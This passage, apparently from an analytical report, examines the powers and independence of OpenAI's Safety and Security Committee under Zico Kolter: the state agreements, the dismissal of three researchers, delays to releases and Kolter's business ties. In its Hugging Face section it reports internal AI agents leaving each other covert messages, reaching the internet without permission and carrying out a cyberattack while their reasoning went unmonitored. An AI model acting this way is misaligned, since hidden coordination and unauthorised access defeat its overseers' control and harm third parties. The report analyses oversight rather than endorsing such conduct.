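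On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to Kolter's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story to The Information about models whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and argued that the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such models. Balesni had been working on those limits with people at other organisations. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, avoid making its models any harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They also worried that colleagues were now afraid to speak.

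OpenAI responded the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said the three had broken clear policies. But the letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with OpenAI working out its internal policies as it went along. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement without seeing the policies and the evidence from OpenAI's inquiry. Neither Forlini nor Chan mentions a reply from the committee. OpenAI did go ahead with its limited pilot for outside evaluators in November.

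A professorship would not have saved the job of any of the three. Tenure only restricts the university, so OpenAI could dismiss Barak on the same grounds it gave for Korbak. A university post to return to might have made it easier for the three to speak out, but they did so within about a week without one. A professor in their place would also have lost access to the models and colleagues that made the job worth taking. Unclear rules about talking to outsiders may be more dangerous for someone like Barak, who teaches, blogs and argues with strangers on public forums. OpenAI might hesitate to fire a Harvard professor because of the publicity, although Madry's position at MIT did not stop it from moving him off the preparedness team.

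## Whether Kolter's committee can stop a release

Before Kolter, OpenAI's board included another university researcher, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who was a director until November 2023. She co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with a rival, and it became part of the conflict that ended with her departure. During that conflict, the board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but he returned within days. Kolter's committee also has legal powers, but it isn't clear that it could still use them in a serious dispute with management.

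### How the committee gained its powers

The Safety and Security Committee could only give advice when OpenAI created it in May 2024. OpenAI asked it to make recommendations to the full board and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman's membership might attract scrutiny, because Leike had just accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

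The committee was still only advisory when Kolter joined that August. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter as chair. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that it could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. The Decoder lists the other members as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Kolter was therefore the only machine learning researcher on the committee.

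| Date | What the committee could do | Directors on it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Make recommendations to the board | Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman, Taylor |
| August 2024 | Make recommendations to the board | The same four, plus Kolter and Nakasone |
| September 2024 | Oversee safety work and delay releases | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman |
| October 2025 | Require safeguards or halt releases, under terms agreed with two states | Four directors, with Kolter as chair |
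| September 2026 | No announced change | Christiano joins |

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) told governments and companies preparing for an AI summit in Paris that the committee could delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved". At the time, the committee's authority came from a written resolution of OpenAI's own board. In its October 2025 agreements with California and Delaware, OpenAI committed to the two states that the committee would have this authority.

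### What the agreements allow

The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) contains four terms that matter most for the committee's power:

- The committee oversees safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The company must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security, and California must receive a copy.
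- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

On paper, these powers are strong. An approval right means the company needs the committee's consent, and the mission rule means a director can't lawfully answer a safety objection by pointing to lost revenue. California can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. Delaware secured very similar terms and, according to Delaware News, also gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

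But the power belongs to the committee, not to Kolter personally. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all sit on both boards, so if all three are still on the committee, Kolter and Christiano can't win a vote without at least one of them. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and the company's own chief compliance officer provides it together with outside lawyers.

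Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see is also limited, because it won't tell him about problems that managers don't report to those directors. A separate clause may be more useful, because it requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this clause to get staff of its own if the rest of the board agreed.

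Under the agreement, OpenAI must warn California before making any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need the state's permission. The Foundation's control of the company also depends on a special class of shares, which the Foundation's board can give up.

Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal but still contrary to the nonprofit's charitable mission in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the news site CalMatters asked OpenAI what safeguards would protect the Foundation's independence and got no response.

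### What Kolter has said about using the power

In an interview with the Associated Press within days of the agreements, Kolter described a very broad remit (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). It included bioweapons, cyberattacks, the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. Mental health was already a pressing concern because the parents of a California teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT were suing OpenAI. In a conversation published by Carnegie Mellon University, Kolter also included effects on jobs and the possibility of a superintelligence that people could not control.

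Kolter told the Associated Press that the new agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He described these as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which sounds weaker than the California agreement's power to halt a release. He declined to say whether the committee had ever held a model back, because its proceedings were confidential.

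Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, had little reason to flatter the company, which had sent a subpoena to his home while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. He still thought Kolter had the right background and seemed a good choice. Calvin was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. He said the commitments could matter a great deal if the directors took them seriously, but might never be put into practice.

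Kolter was more forthcoming when he testified for OpenAI on 12 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose to enrich themselves. According to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, and that waiting for it had delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

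This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what management proposes. Kolter was testifying for the defence, but he was under oath and describing events that could be checked against OpenAI's records. It is hard to judge how much the two requests achieved, because in the published extracts he did not name the models or give the reasons for the delays or their length. The requests may have led to a week's wait for test results, or to a month's delay that let a competitor release first.

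OpenAI's managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for things they were willing to give. If Altman had refused to accept a delay and then given way, that would have been much better evidence of the committee's independent power.

Kolter also told the court, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He said about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety. Musk's lawyer cast doubt on what directors are told, saying that Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, had accused Altman of lying, including about the company's safety processes. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, so the outcome did not settle whether OpenAI had put profit first.

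### The Hugging Face incident

The July attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's internal testing. Toner (2026) called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. The power to stop a release would not have prevented it, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so the testing fell within that remit. It is less clear whether the committee could have stopped the tests. The California agreement allows it to require "mitigation measures", but the only example given is halting a release. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the approval right or explained which decisions it counts as matters of "safety and security".

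The committee may also have known nothing about the danger. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, and testing resumed. OpenAI had been monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

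OpenAI acknowledges that poor escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident. If a warning doesn't reach the managers in charge, it probably won't reach outside directors either, especially ones who reported working about five hours a week in 2024.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation, but the company's long account of the incident, published on 26 August, never mentions the committee. The account does name the security firm CrowdStrike and the two outside groups that investigated, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI promises clearer rules about who can stop a training or testing run and who can approve restarting it, but does not indicate whether the committee will have a say. Korbak and his two dismissed colleagues addressed their October letter partly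 to the committee, although the public could not see its part in the investigation.

### The release of Astra

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and paused a significant number of projects involving its next model, Astra, until they could meet a tougher security standard. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI announced that it had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The pauses suggest that OpenAI will sometimes accept delays for the sake of safety, but outsiders can't tell from them whether Kolter's committee demanded them, approved them or simply heard about them.

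The committee faced an awkward decision over Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for deciding when a model is safe to release, has a "critical" level for the most dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI judged that Astra had critical capabilities in cyberattacks, it had not updated the framework since April 2025 and had not written the safeguards for that level, which it had promised to do before any model reached it. On 18 August it said it would update the framework, but Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising safeguards just as it needed them.

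The committee's right to go beyond OpenAI's thresholds is valuable in such a case because Kolter can object without waiting for new rules. But without an agreed standard, it is harder for him to show that a release should not go ahead, and harder for others to judge his decision.

OpenAI released Astra around the start of September. A Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (10 September 2026), reports that the committee had the final say over new models, including Astra. It also reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. He may have discussed the incidents at a university event or somewhere less prominent, but news coverage up to early December does not appear to include a statement from him.

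Later in September, OpenAI delayed a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) attributes the delay to safety concerns among the company's researchers, who had to weigh the model's improved abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly. Her staff may have prompted the delay without any intervention from the committee, or they may have raised their concerns knowing that Kolter and Christiano would ask about them.

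A veto can work without being used, because managers who expect the committee to reject a poorly tested model may fix it before asking for approval. The committee would then have few formal delays to report, but so might a committee that managers ignored. Confidentiality makes it difficult to tell these two cases apart. Some of it is justified, since publishing discussions of a model's security weaknesses could help attackers, and employees may speak more freely if their words stay private. But these reasons don't obviously apply to a statement, made some months after a release, that the committee delayed it for three weeks to get a particular safeguard in place.

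Christiano joined the committee as it was facing these questions, and wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously its other members took the risk of losing control of AI. He published this on the day of his appointment, so it reflects first impressions more than experience of the committee's work.

The committee's resources are a more practical concern. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Almost a year earlier, Calvin had said his optimism depended on there being staff. He is one of the report's five signatories, so the finding is partly his own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Kolter's committee therefore seems to depend largely on information from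 the company's 200 or so safety staff, who report to the managers whose decisions the committee reviews. The new outside assessors at OpenAI could help, particularly Transluce, which has promised the committee its unredacted findings.

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public could test the arrangement further. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive the sale. It has also asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee has delayed models and whether it reviewed the contract with the Department of War. The company could answer in the annual public report that its agreement with California requires.

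### Kolter's other business ties

Kolter is a co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, and a chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. OpenAI disclosed his posts at both firms when it appointed him, and he lists them in his biography, but disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest.

The Bosch post seems less troubling, because Bosch's main business is not building or testing frontier AI models. Gray Swan's business is closer to the committee's work. If it tested models for OpenAI, Kolter could be judging the safety of a model OpenAI was paying his firm to examine, and he might hesitate to upset a customer. If it worked for OpenAI's competitors, they could benefit from a delay he ordered. An AI security firm might also gain from stricter safety requirements, so the conflict would not necessarily make him too lenient.

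Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and also co-founded Gray Swan, faced a similar problem and chose to give up his stake in the company. Kolter's biography doesn't mention whether he holds shares, though founders usually do. The argument for selling any shares he holds is at least as strong as it was for Hendrycks, because Kolter votes on whether OpenAI can release its products, while Hendrycks was an advocate for AI safety with no such vote at any company.

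Supporters can reasonably reply that experts tend to have industry ties. Kolter knows how to defeat the safeguards of language models because he has spent years doing it, and Gray Swan applies the same kind of knowledge. A rule against any connection with the industry would exclude many of the people best able to question OpenAI's engineers, and might leave the committee with directors who had no conflicts but couldn't tell when a safety test was inadequate. This is a good argument for appointing Kolter but a weaker one for letting him keep a financial interest, since selling shares would not make him less expert.

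Instead of selling, Kolter could recuse himself, or step out of decisions where he has a conflict. That would work well enough if Gray Swan had tested one minor product. But if the firm regularly worked on OpenAI's main models, he would have to miss the decisions for which the committee most needs him. Until Christiano arrived, the committee had no other AI researcher to take his place.

When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment, it did not explain what would lead him to recuse himself. The OpenAI Foundation gave more detail about Christiano, who is also a senior adviser at the US government's AI testing centre. He will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models. A similar public statement about Kolter and Gray Swan would reveal little about OpenAI's or Gray Swan's technology.
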